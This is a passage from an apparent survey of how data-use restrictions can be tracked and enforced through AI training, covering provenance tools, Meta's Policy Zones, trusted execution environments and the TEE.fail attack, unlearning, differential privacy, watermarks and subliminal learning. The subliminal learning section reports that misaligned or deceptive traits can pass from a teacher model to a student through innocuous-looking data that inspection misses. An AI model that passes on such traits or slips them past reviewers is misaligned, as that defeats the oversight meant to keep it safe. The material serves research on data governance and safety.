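The overhead depends on the software and the data. With Hugging Face's tools, processing the Wikipedia pages became 1.3% to 4.0% slower. With Datatrove, another common toolkit, the slowdown was 2.1% to 19.0%, and it reached 41.2% on Linux source code, where the files were smaller and quicker to process. The Wikipedia records also took up roughly a quarter to a third more storage. This overhead seems acceptable for a developer who wants to honour refusals, but it is harder to justify for a volunteer who gets nothing in return.

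OriginBlame's limits are more serious than its costs. Curators can't add its records to an existing dataset, which excludes most collections in use now. The program only preserves what the curator already knows about who wrote something. If duplicate removal had kept the tourist board's reprint, OriginBlame would record the tourist board as the source. It also tracks only the direct link from a source to the final output, not the stages in between.

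Editing a record changes its hash and breaks the link. Xue changed or deleted some of the text, added new lines, and then tested a repair method that looks for records with a similar meaning. Exact and approximate matching together recovered 96% to 98% of the links.

Xue also tested whether knowing the right records helps after training, using unlearning, which adjusts a trained model to weaken the influence of chosen data. Xue fine-tuned a small language model on questions and answers from 10,000 Wikipedia pages, then tried to make it unlearn the records of three contributors. Before unlearning, the model could complete 76% of the tested answers from partial prompts. After unlearning with the more effective of two methods, it could still complete 50%, 88% and 79% of the answers from the three contributors' records.

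By one measure, choosing the records precisely let the model keep more of its other knowledge than unlearning the same number of random records did, but a second measure showed no consistent difference. Xue attributes the remaining answers to the model absorbing knowledge "beyond record boundaries". Wikipedia repeats many facts across pages by different people, so the model may have learned the same fact from records that Xue left alone. These results come from single runs on one small model, and stronger unlearning might have worked better.

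If one newspaper restricts training on its article about ferry delays, but three others cover the delays and allow training, a model could reproduce every fact in the restricted article without having been trained on it. A complete provenance record would let a developer remove the article before training, but it would not show which of the four newspapers a later answer came from.

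## Can software and hardware enforce restrictions while a model is trained?

OriginBlame's records can help a curator find a restricted article, but they don't stop anyone from training on it. Some companies have software that blocks such training before it starts, at least for data inside their own systems. This is much harder between organisations that don't trust each other, because whoever runs the training computers can normally read and copy everything on them.

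### Blocking a job inside one company

Meta (2024) says it used to limit the purposes for which its engineers could use people's data through access lists for individual datasets. Engineers had to keep data with different permitted purposes in separate places, and someone had to check regularly that each place still served a single purpose. Meta says that adding data lineage, a record of which datasets came from which, worked at a small scale but still left many individual datasets to audit. As part of a larger programme called Privacy Aware Infrastructure, the company then built Policy Zones, which applies information flow control, the approach behind CamFlow, to its data warehouse.

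Meta (2025) illustrates the system with records of when Messenger delivered people's messages. An engineer attaches the label MESSAGING_DATA to the code that logs these records, and a central configuration lists the purposes that the label permits. Suppose an analyst writes a query that counts the messages each user sends per day and saves the counts in a new table. Before the query runs, a parser works out which tables it reads and writes. A policy service collects the limits on all the source tables and blocks the query if any of them forbids the query's purpose, or if the new table lacks the label. A second service makes a final check when the query opens the tables.

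Training jobs work in much the same way. Each job has a "model type", which records its business purpose, such as filtering spam messages. When the job reads labelled data, the software gives the job the same label and also labels everything the job writes, including temporary tables and the finished model. If an engineer later loads the stored model to train it further, the label applies to the new job too. Within its own systems, Meta therefore treats the weights as inheriting the restrictions on the training data, a question that many licences leave open.

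According to Meta, Policy Zones controls access to millions of datasets, analyses tens of millions of data flows a day, and makes trillions of checks an hour on whether users have consented to a particular use. So labels can follow data through a very large system, but these figures don't show how often restricted data gets past the checks.

Policy Zones requires every output to be at least as restricted as its inputs, which causes the same problem as the union rule for merged datasets. Even a query that uses a labelled table only incidentally passes the label on to everything made from its output. Meta's engineers call this label creep. In the talk *Policy Zones*, Meta engineer Waye (2025) lists avoiding it among the main challenges in designing the system. Meta's remedy is reclassification, which stops the label from spreading once the output is no longer sensitive. Depending on the label,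 this may require expert review or a technique such as differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the results reveal very little about any one person.

An earlier version of Policy Zones had a richer policy language and didn't need reclassification, but engineers struggled to work out why it had blocked something. Meta replaced that language with simple labels and now handles subtle cases through reclassification. This makes everyday work easier, but much of the real policy is now in these exceptions.

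The parser handles SQL, the standard language for database queries, but some jobs run ordinary program code, which is harder to analyse. Meta still keeps the data for some of those jobs separate. Labelling an old dataset can also break jobs that people depend on, so a tool first simulates the effects and "suspends" the affected flows until engineers fix them. Because the stated aim is to avoid interrupting production, "suspends" seems to mean that the old flows continue for a while as tracked exceptions.

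A company could use the same design for a "no AI training" label. Once an engineer had labelled a dataset containing the ferry article, every cleaned or merged version would have the label too, and the software would block training jobs from reading it. But Policy Zones mostly labels whole datasets, so the company would first have to move restricted articles into a separate dataset. Otherwise one article would keep the entire collection out of training. Someone would also have to recognise the article when it arrived, even in the tourist board's reprint.

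Outsiders have to take all of this on trust because Meta writes the labels, approves the reclassifications and controls the computers. This arrangement is reasonable if a company wants to prevent mistakes by its own engineers, but a hospital that sent patient records to such a company couldn't check whether the labels were still in force.

### Training on records that nobody can read

In *Styx*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Ohio State and Purdue universities try to solve the hospital's problem by combining sticky policies with a trusted execution environment (TEE). A TEE is a hardware-protected area designed to stop the machine's owner from reading or altering the code and data inside it. In their main example, several hospitals want to train a cancer classifier together without showing each other their patients' records.

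A TEE with remote attestation is not enough by itself. Attestation tells the hospitals which program is running by giving them its hash, but they would still have to read the program's code to know that it doesn't leak records, and the company that wrote it may want to keep the code secret. Styx therefore treats the training program as possibly malicious and runs it in a sandbox. The program can compute whatever it likes there, but all its inputs and outputs pass through Styx's own software, which anyone can inspect. The process has six steps:

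1. Each hospital's software combines its records with a policy and a few facts about the data, such as the number of records, and encrypts all of it as one package. Only an identifier and the address of a key service remain readable.
2. The hospital gives the decryption key to the key service, which runs in a TEE of its own.
3. The organisation doing the training loads its program into the sandbox, inside another TEE, and the program requests the hospitals' packages.
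4. The key service uses remote attestation to check that the hardware and the Styx software are genuine. It then releases the keys to Styx, but not to the training program.
5. Styx decrypts the packages and checks all their policies together. A policy can restrict which program uses the records, what other data the program combines them with, and what it may output. If any check fails, the program sees no records at all.
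6. The program trains the model and proposes a policy for it. Styx compares the proposal with every hospital's output rules and, if it complies, encrypts the model and its policy as a new package.

Unlike in the HP scheme, the readable records exist only inside the TEE, and the model can't leave without its own policy.

The rules about combining data are the most unusual part. A hospital may not want its patients to dominate the model, so its policy can cap its share of the training records. If hospital i contributes nᵢ records and sets a cap of cᵢ, Styx allows the training only if

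nᵢ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ) ≤ cᵢ

for every one of the k hospitals. In the paper's worked example, hospital A has 100 records and a cap of 60%, B has 50 records and a cap of 30%, and C has 50 records and a cap of 40%. Together they have 200 records, so their shares are 50%, 25% and 25%, and the check succeeds. Without C, the shares of A and B would rise to 66.7% and 33.3%. Both would exceed their caps, and Styx would refuse to start.

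Zhao and colleagues also mention a cap of 20%. If B chose that cap, its 25% share would be too high, and the group would need at least 250 records in total to include B's 50. If every hospital chose 20%, at least five would have to take part, because three hospitals could supply at most 60% of the data between them. Policies that are sensible individually can therefore make the joint project impossible, much as incompatible share-alike licences do.

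The three hospitals jointly own the finished model. Its policy lets A send ten queries a minute and B and C five each, in proportion to their data. A hospital can fine-tune the model with an approved program, but the new version must keep all the old constraints and can add more.

### From a small classifier to a large model

The team tested Styx by training a support vector machine, a simple and fairly old classifier, on a public breast-cancer dataset. Three simulated hospitals each supplied three copies of the dataset. The first time Styx needed a hospital's key, attestation and key delivery took about 135 milliseconds. Loading another package from the same hospital took about 0.11 milliseconds, and each later policy step took roughly 2 milliseconds or less.

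These delays would hardly matter in a training run that lasts weeks. At that speed, loading a separate package for each of the 9.7 billion documents left after Olmo's developers removed duplicates would take roughly 12 days on one machine, or three hours on 100 machines. Evaluating the policies would add more time.

The sandbox adds more overhead. Standard computing tasks ran about 2.2 times slower inside it on average. When the team moved the heavy computation into a trusted library outside the sandbox, the slowdown fell to 1.03 times, but that test ran existing models and didn't train new ones. The hospitals would also have to trust the library as well as Styx.

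The main obstacle for large models is hardware. The test machine had 2 gibibytes of protected memory, while the weights of a model with 8 billion parameters take up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Developers train such models on graphics processors (GPUs), and Styx can't yet enforce policies inside them. The experiment suggests that checking policies adds little overhead, but it doesn't show that anyone could train a large language model this way.

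Customers can rent GPUs that have their own confidential mode. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) notes that Google Cloud offers protected virtual machines with Nvidia's H100 chips. The calculations themselves run at almost full speed in this mode. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) measured a difference of about 0.2% for matrix multiplication on a newer Nvidia chip, and traced the delays to the connection between the GPU and the rest of the machine.

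Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, also measured training. They work for Confidential.ai, which has an obvious interest in the technology. On eight GPUs, a training step for a model with 41 billion parameters took 13.95 seconds without confidential mode and 15.8 seconds with it, about 13% longer. A second model of similar size but different design slowed by 11%. With a more compact number format, the first model slowed by 24%. The extra time came from encrypting the traffic between GPUs.

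A developer might well accept a 13% slowdown in exchange for valuable data. But all eight GPUs were in one machine, and developers train the largest models on thousands of GPUs in many machines. Confidential mode blocks the usual direct transfers between GPUs in different machines, so the data has to take a slower route through the machines' main processors. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how much this slows training. They also assumed that the hardware protection works, rather than testing it.

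### Bringing the program to the data

Google already uses TEEs to enforce access policies in a narrower setting. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company studies people's use of AI features without letting its staff read their text. In one example, Google counted the topics of transcripts in its Recorder app. Each device encrypts its data, attaches a policy and uploads both. The policy lists the exact programs allowed to process the data, their order and their privacy settings. A key service in a TEE gives decryption keys only to those programs. A small language model assigns each transcript a topic, another program adds up the topics and applies differential privacy, and Google's analysts see only the noisy totals.

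Styx can sandbox a program that nobody has inspected, whereas Google publishes the code of its approved programs. Google also records the policies and the key service's software in a public log, and a device uploads data only after confirming that both are there. Outsiders can therefore check the rules themselves, which they can't do with Policy Zones.

Google's system also comes closer to enforcing "delete after three years" than the HP scheme did. The key service erases each key when it expires. An intermediate file can't outlast its source data, because the service won't release an input's key if that key would expire before the output's key. Since nobody outside a TEE ever had a readable copy, erasing the key makes the data useless. However, giving the key service a clock that the operator can't influence is hard, so Cheu and colleagues describe the time limit as best-effort and say that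 outsiders can't verify it. The system also produces statistics rather than new models, and GPU support was still only planned in October 2025.

In *The Data Station*, Castro Fernandez, Chard and colleagues (2020) proposed a more general service based on the same principle. A user who wants a classifier describes the task, supplies test examples and sets a minimum accuracy, such as 80%. The station finds suitable data, trains the model and lets the user send it questions. The user can't download the data or, by default, the model. Since everything made from a dataset also stays in the station, the operator can find and delete it all if someone withdraws their data.

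*Data Station* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes a version built for groups of organisations, such as chemical companies that want to pool expensive simulations. Each permission names a person, a function and a dataset, so an owner could let one researcher train on the simulations but not copy them. The software records every attempted use in a log that auditors can read. If the members don't trust whoever runs the station, it can run in a trusted execution environment (TEE). In tests, it produced more accurate models in much less time than federated learning, in which each organisation trains on its own data and shares only model updates.

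The Data Station lets data owners provide training as a service instead of handing over a copy of their data, roughly as streaming did for films. But users can't look at the data to judge whether it suits their task, which Castro Fernandez and colleagues list as an open problem. AI developers learn a great deal from reading samples of their training data and fixing the problems they find, so many would probably resist using data they can't see if they could get similar data elsewhere.

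### Controlled access to hazardous biological data

Bringing the program to the data is most attractive when few people need the data and nobody has published it yet, as with new measurements of dangerous viruses. Bloomfield, Berke and their co-authors propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, with higher levels for data that is more likely to help a model learn dangerous skills.

| Level | Typical data | Proposed access |
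|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
| 1 | Genomes and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and limits on downloads |
| 2 | Measurements of traits such as host range, for viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Verified identity |
| 3 | Measurements of traits such as transmissibility, for viruses likely to infect people | Approval of the intended use, in a trusted research environment |
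| 4 | Data on variants of potential pandemic viruses with enhanced transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion | Advance screening, in a trusted research environment |

A trusted research environment is a secure computing service where approved researchers run programs on data they can't download. Staff or software check the results before release. OpenSAFELY gives researchers this kind of access to health records in England. Bloomfield and colleagues would also bar researchers from exporting the weights of models trained on highly hazardous data.

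The proposal covers only newly created data, since many virus genomes are already public. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would apply to private laboratories as well as government-funded ones. Researchers would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal them. The proposal would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a major outbreak, when fast sharing can save lives.

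Scientists have good reasons to worry about such a system. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide on access to genetic data, and some applicants have found their decisions arbitrary. Secure environments with enough computing power for AI are expensive, and existing ones haven't handled large training runs. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge these problems and want Congress to pay for a shared platform. They argue that clear, narrow rules now would be better than hasty ones after an accident.

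The levels also assume that a model needs data on a trait to predict it well. The evidence is mixed. Removing viral proteins from the training data of ESM3, a protein model, made it noticeably worse at tasks involving viruses. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that testers who gave ESM3 parts of known hazardous proteins could often get it to reconstruct the rest. The review therefore treats data exclusion as one of several safeguards, along with restricted access to models and monitoring of their use.

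*BioTIER* (2026) applies tiers to models as well as data. It recommends keeping a very narrow set of the most dangerous topics out of training altogether. Developers could still train models on a broader set of dual-use research, but would have to limit access to those models to verified scientists.

### What the data owner still has to trust

A hospital that uses Styx no longer has to trust the training program or the staff who run it, but it has to trust the chip maker, which designs the protected area and provides the cryptographic basis for proving that a machine is genuine. Cheu and colleagues state that their system assumes the chip maker and the operator don't collude. Neither Google's system nor Styx fully deals with side channels, in which someone learns about protected data indirectly, for instance from a program's timing.

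Attestation is reliable only if its keys stay secret. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device placed between a server's processor and its memory chips to record the traffic. According to The Hacker News (2025), this let them extract secret attestation keys from fully updated machines and use them to run AI workloads without protection on systems that were supposed to be using Nvidia's confidential mode. Intel said in its *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement that its technology is still not designed to prevent physical attacks of this kind. AMD planned no fix either, and there was no evidence at the time that anyone had used the attack outside research.

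The hospital also depends on whoever writes the policies to get them right, because the hardware will enforce a rule even if it doesn't do what the hospital wanted. In the simplified rule printed in the Styx paper, the software compares each package with the cap rather than adding up all the packages from one hospital. If hospital A supplied two packages of 100 records and the other two hospitals supplied 50 records each, A would have two thirds of the data, which is above its 60% cap. But each of A's packages would be only one third of the total, so the check would succeed.

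Finally, there must be no other usable copy of the data. This assumption is reasonable for a hospital's records or a new laboratory measurement, but it is false for the ferry article and most of what AI developers take from the web.

Supporters can fairly say that a TEE requires less trust than a contract, which is the realistic alternative. Under a contract, the hospital relies on every administrator at the company, on the company's security, and on somebody noticing a breach. With a TEE, a careless employee can't copy the records by accident, and anyone who wants them has to attack the hardware deliberately, which would be very hard to defend in court. Xia and colleagues add that many organisations currently avoid the risk by not sharing data at all, so even imperfect protection could make useful projects possible.

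The case against hardware enforcement is strongest when the developer owns the data centre. The TEE.fail attack requires physical access to the machine, and such a developer has unlimited access and possibly a strong motive. One successful attack could also be enough, as it was with some DRM systems, because an attacker with a stolen attestation key could pose as a genuine machine to many data owners until somebody discovered the theft. Data owners can reduce this risk by requiring that training take place at an independent cloud provider, which has much less of a motive to attack the machines, so that the developer has no physical access to them.

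These assumptions seem worth accepting for patient records and new pathogen data, because the owner can withhold the data from anyone who refuses the conditions. A newspaper whose articles are already in Common Crawl cannot withhold them in this way.

Even an owner with leverage has to decide what happens to the model. The hospitals can keep theirs encrypted and answer a limited number of queries, which also suits a company that sells access to a model. But a developer who wants to publish the weights needs a policy that lets them leave the TEE unencrypted, and after that Styx can't check what anyone does with them.

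## Do restrictions survive in the trained model?

People who download a model's published weights get a large file of numbers and none of the training data. It is unclear whether the restrictions on the data still apply to that file, both because the law is unsettled and because no part of the file corresponds to any one document.

A training program works through the data in batches. For each document in a batch, it computes a gradient, the direction in which changing the weights would increase the model's errors on that document fastest. It then averages the gradients and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction:

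w(t+1) = w(t) − η × (average gradient over batch t, computed at w(t))

Here w(t) stands for all the weights before step t, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

The finished weights are the starting weights plus all the steps, but subtracting a document's step doesn't undo the document's effect, because each gradient depends on the current weights, which depend on every earlier batch. Suppose a model has a single weight w, which starts at 0, that η is 0.5, and that each document pulls w towards some number x, with gradient w − x. A first document with x = 4 moves w from 0 to 2, and a second with x = 8 moves it from 2 to 5. Subtracting the first document's step of 2 from 5 gives 3, but training on only the second document would have moved w from 0 to 4.

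A real model has billions of weights, and a 400-token article might make up one ten-thousandth of a batch. The article changes the weights only slightly, but perhaps hundreds of thousands of later training steps start from those changed weights.

The two simplest rules for inheritance both give bad results. The union rule would restrict nearly every large model, just as it does nearly every large dataset. A rule that the weights inherit nothing would let anyone remove a restriction by training on the data. A company could train a model on a non-commercial archive until the model can reproduce it, then sell the model without conditions.

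### Is a model a copy of its training data?

A possible compromise is to apply a document's restrictions only if someone can recover the document from the model. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) shows how much recoverability differs between two novels in the training data of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Given a snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the model generated nearly the whole 304-page book, with a 99.2% match to the original. The same procedure failed to reproduce Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*. The model continued the opening with new text, although it named the hero, James Stark, whose name wasn't in the prompt.

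In the first case, which researchers call memorisation, the model gives one particular sequence far more probability than any alternative. A sequence is more likely to be memorised if the training data contains repeated copies of it. But two earlier Llama models had memorised much less of the same books, so a finding about one model is weak evidence about another. Failing to extract a text doesn't prove that the model hasn't memorised it, since newer methods keep finding memorised text that older ones missed.

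Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to decide that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. (Lemley used to represent AI developers in several of these lawsuits.) By that test, Llama 3.1 70B contains *Harry Potter* but not *Sandman Slim*. The hard cases are works that appear once in hundreds or thousands of attempts with the same prompt, because if a model contains a text that it outputs once in 1,000 attempts, it is difficult to explain why it doesn't also contain the other 999 outputs.

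If a model's weights contain a copy of a book, everyone who downloads the weights makes another copy, even if nobody ever asks the model for the book. *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (2025) argues that some memorisation is practically unavoidable, so developers who want to share a model safely should train it only on data they are also allowed to share.

*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) replies that extracting a text doesn't prove that the model holds a copy, because the person extracting it often supplies part of the text and knows what to look for. The paper gives the example of an encrypted PDF whose key nobody has, which contains all the information in the document but arguably isn't a copy. This objection is reasonable for tests that supply 50 tokens of a passage to get the next 50, but it is much weaker for *Harry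 Potter*, where anyone can look up the snippet that serves as the key and the model generates the other 300 pages.

Courts have disagreed too. In late 2025 a Munich court found that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics, a decision now under appeal, while a London court found that the image model Stable Diffusion was not a copy of Getty's photographs. US judges have mostly rejected the broader claim that a model is a derivative work of everything in its training data, because they consider a work derivative only if it is substantially similar to the original.

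Even a clear copyright test would leave out many of the restrictions data owners want. The newspaper with the ferry article refused training altogether, and a hospital would object to a model that revealed a diagnosis in different words. A contract can cover any model trained on the data, regardless of what the model has memorised, but it normally binds only the people who agreed to it.

### Limiting the influence of each document

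Developers can also train a model in a way that prevents any one document from mattering much. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee of this kind. A training program satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

P(result from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′ is in S) + δ.

A smaller ε means a stronger guarantee, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) explains that the usual method is to clip each example's gradient to a maximum size and add random noise at every training step. The guarantee then covers any later use of the weights.

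With ε = 1, the factor e^ε is about 2.7. If a model trained without a patient's record has a 1% chance of linking that patient to an illness, adding the record can raise the chance to at most about 2.7%, ignoring δ.

The guarantee weakens quickly when several records are about the same thing. For k related records, the factor becomes e^(kε), so ten documents with ε = 1 give e^10, or about 22,000. Multiplying a 1% chance by that factor gives a bound far above 100%, which provides no protection. The records' true influence may be much smaller. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that such general conversions from one record to a group are usually loose, and derives more precise ones for particular methods.

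Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter language model trained with differential privacy from the start. The guarantee, with ε of at most 2, covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than each person or publisher. The data mixture could include a document up to seven times, and each repeat counts as a separate record. For a short document that appeared seven times, the simple bound on how much its inclusion could change the probability of any output would be a factor of e^14, or about 1.2 million. However, Google detected no memorisation when it tested about a million training samples, whereas every Gemma model without differential privacy had some.

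This protection made the model much less capable. Google judged the model to be about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 11.2, compared with 39.8 for an ordinary Gemma model of the same size and 6.0 for a version of GPT-2 from 2019.

Adding differential privacy only during fine-tuning costs less, but it still affects what the model learns. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned an older model, GPT-J, on Wikipedia articles. These included 124 on AI topics, mostly about products that didn't exist when GPT-J's original training data ended. The model then wrote its own articles on those topics, and an automated checker compared the claims with Wikipedia:

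| Fine-tuning | Claims supported |
|---|---|
| None | 32.9% |
| Without differential privacy | 37.7% |
| With ε = 16 | 33.8% |
| With ε = 8 | 31.6% |

At ε = 8, the model gained nothing measurable from the new articles, even though that setting formally allows a single record to change the probability of an output by a factor of about 3,000. Ramesh and colleagues found that a model trained with differential privacy learned a fact only after it had appeared several times.

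Differential privacy partly does what the hospital wants for medical records, since researchers need patterns across many patients, not the details of one. It is poorly suited to enforcing a refusal to allow training, because a developer who trains on the ferry article with differential privacy has still trained on it. A publisher with thousands of articles also gets practically no formal guarantee for them as a group.

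### Keeping the data in separate modules

If the problem is that training mixes all the data together, developers could keep some of it separate. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the Allen Institute and several universities in which each restricted dataset has its own set of weights.

The developers first train a public model on unrestricted data. Each data owner takes a copy, freezes its weights and trains an extra module with it on their own data, which nobody else needs to see. The developers then combine the modules into one model. A small component called a router compares each token with a numerical profile of every module and uses the modules that fit best. Whoever runs the model can withdraw a dataset by deleting that dataset's module and profile.

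Shi and colleagues tested this with seven datasets, including news, code and Reddit posts, that stood in for restricted ones. The average score on 31 tasks rose from 42.4 for the public model to 52.4 with all the modules. In a smaller version with three added datasets, FlexOlmo scored 47.8. A single model trained on all the same data scored 51.5 but took twice as much computation. Another trained on half the data, with the same computation as FlexOlmo, scored 46.3. Removing the news module made the model worse at writing news and had little effect on unrelated tasks.

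Deleting a module from the best version doesn't quite remove everything, because that version includes an optional last step that tunes the router while all the modules are present. The remaining profiles may therefore have adapted slightly to the deleted module. Skipping this step lowers the score by only about one point (from 52.4 to 51.3), which seems worthwhile for a cleaner removal.

A bigger limitation is the size of the modules, since FlexOlmo has only seven removable ones and a web crawl covers millions of publishers. If the news module was trained on the ferry article, removing the article means dropping the whole module or retraining it. Dropping the module doesn't help if the public model was trained on the tourist board's reprint. Whoever runs the model also decides which modules to use, so once all the modules are public, a data owner who withdraws has to rely on every user to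 delete the right one.

A module can reveal some of its training data while in use. Shi and colleagues gave the model the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematics documents and counted how often it produced a close match to the rest. The rate was 0.7% with the mathematics module and 0.1% for a public model not trained on the documents. They recommend adding differential privacy if a module's data is sensitive.

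Separate modules seem most useful for a licence that may expire, such as a news archive available for three years. The developer knows in advance which data it may have to remove and can plan for that.

### Removing data after training

If the data is mixed into one set of weights, the only sure remedy is to delete the document and retrain from scratch. For FlexOlmo's public model, which is small by current standards, this would mean running 512 GPUs for three days, or about 37,000 GPU-hours, to remove one document. A developer could save up removal requests and apply them to its next model, but the old model would stay in use until then. Retraining also doesn't change copies of the old weights that people have downloaded.

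Sharded retraining reduces the cost. The developer divides the data into parts called shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers. To remove a document, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. With 20 equal shards, one removal costs about 5% of a full retraining. But if 20 documents are scattered at random, the expected share of shards to retrain is

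1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64,

or about 13 of the 20. Putting each publisher's work in a single shard would help. The method has a cost in quality as well, because each model learns from only a twentieth of the data, and large language models depend on having a lot of it.

Most research has therefore gone into approximate unlearning, which usually aims for a model that behaves as if the developer had retrained it without the unwanted documents. A common method reverses the training updates for those documents, so that each step makes the model worse at predicting them, and also trains the model on other data to limit damage to its other abilities.

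*SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, concludes that existing methods tend to hide knowledge instead of erasing it. Adversarial prompts can bring the knowledge back, as can fine-tuning on related but harmless data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that knowledge returned even when the fine-tuning data contained none of the unlearned text. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) recovered supposedly forgotten knowledge without changing the weights, by emphasising key words in the prompt.

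*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) tested a new unlearning method by fine-tuning the model again on the data it was supposed to have forgotten. The model regained the knowledge more slowly than with older methods, but still faster than a model retrained without that data learned it. Unlearning does seem to remove something, though. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026), models that relearned the material recovered only part of their original performance, and the shortfall was larger when the researchers had removed more.

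How much this matters depends on who has the weights. If a company offers a model only as a service, it controls fine-tuning and can filter the output, so hiding a memorised article may be enough to stop the model from reciting it. If the weights are public, anyone can fine-tune the model and perhaps bring the article back. A person whose consent has expired could reasonably object in either case, because the developer promised to delete the data and has only made it harder to find. Unlearning also requires a list of what to remove, and in Xue's test of OriginBlame even a precise list was not enough.

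### Training on another model's outputs

Developers often train a new model partly on text that an older model generated. This is called distillation when the new model (the student) learns to imitate the older one (the teacher). A restriction on the teacher's training data would have to pass through the teacher's weights and outputs to reach the student.

The terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and others forbid customers from using outputs to develop competing models. Like a notice on a web page, these terms can become separated from the text they cover. They bind the customer who accepted them, but if that customer posts a chatbot's answers on a forum, the next person to collect the answers may never see the terms.

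A watermark can leave evidence in the text itself. While a language model generates text, the software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to put part of the vocabulary on a "green list", and makes the model choose green tokens slightly more often. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can detect the watermark by counting the green tokens. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) found that a model fine-tuned on watermarked text picks up a detectable trace of the watermark.

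*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) explains the test. The tester feeds watermarked text to the suspect model, records the token it rates most likely at each point, and counts how many of those tokens are green. The tester leaves out repeated phrases because the model might copy them from its input. Suppose half the vocabulary is green at any point. In 10,000 independent predictions, a model that was not trained on text with this watermark should choose about 5,000 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 50. It would reach 5,200 by chance only about three times in 100,000.

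This evidence is useful to a company that suspects a competitor, but it has limits. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) estimates that a tester needs about 1,000 queries if the suspect model is available only as a service, and it mostly doesn't examine attempts to remove the watermark. Without a watermark, detection is difficult in most realistic situations. A positive result also doesn't show how the developer got the text, which might have come from that forum. And the watermark identifies the teacher's text, not the restrictions on the teacher's own training data.

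### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues published experiments on an effect they called subliminal learning. The results make it doubtful that a student model can freely use a teacher model's text just because developers have read it and found nothing from a restricted source.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated and extended the experiments. They gave a teacher an instruction such as "You love owls" and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that wasn't a correctly formatted list, kept 10,000, and fine-tuned a student on them. The student started as the same model as the teacher, but without the instruction. A second student, for comparison, learned from numbers by a teacher with no such instruction.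 The researchers then asked both students about their favourites.

The largest effects involved politicians. In one case, a version of the Qwen model named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured him, while the comparison student named him in about 0.06%. But for a few animals, such as elephants, the student became less likely to name the teacher's favourite. The effect was also weaker in the Gemma model than in Qwen, and almost absent in Ministral.

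Inspecting the numbers didn't reveal the preference. A simple classifier scored 0.53 at distinguishing the biased teacher's lists from ordinary ones, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found a partial explanation in Pythia, a family of small models. The researchers replaced each number in a list with one drawn at random, keeping only the overall frequencies of the teacher's numbers. The new lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo, another model family.

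A reviewer who read the lists one by one would find nothing to remove, because much of the signal can be in small differences across thousands of harmless records. Statistical methods for finding such data exist, but *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that they require the investigator to know which trait to look for.

Some researchers think the effect is too fragile to matter much. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model gets before a conversation. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of answers when the system prompt was the same as in training, but in 12.9% when it was empty.

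Tang and colleagues later produced the effect in Pythia while training all the weights, so it doesn't require LoRA. The effect's sensitivity to prompts is a better reason for doubt, since an effect that depends on one system prompt may never appear in ordinary use.

Researchers also disagree about whether traits can pass between different models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction, but Tang and colleagues found weak transfer between Pythia and OLMo. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any comparison student, and the typical increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. Across the two families, 14% of students did, and the typical increase among them was 2.5 points. The risk is therefore mostly within a family of related models. Developers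 often train within a family, for example when they use one version of a model to write training data for the next.

These experiments transferred preferences, but they don't show that a student could reproduce the ferry article after reading lists of numbers. The results probably matter little for copyright opt-outs. They matter more for safety exclusions, which are meant to stop a model from learning something harmful. The original experiments also transmitted misaligned behaviour. If a developer keeps examples of deceptive behaviour out of a student's training data, but a teacher trained on those examples writes the student's exercises, checking the exercises may not be enough to stop the student from learning to deceive.

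Lineage, the record of which model generated which data, would at least show that the student was trained on the teacher's output. A developer can store the teacher's name and version with each generated example. Someone would still have to decide which restrictions the student inherits. Lineage also goes back only to the teacher, and the teacher's developer may not have disclosed the data used to train it.

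## What does the law add when a restriction is ignored or removed?

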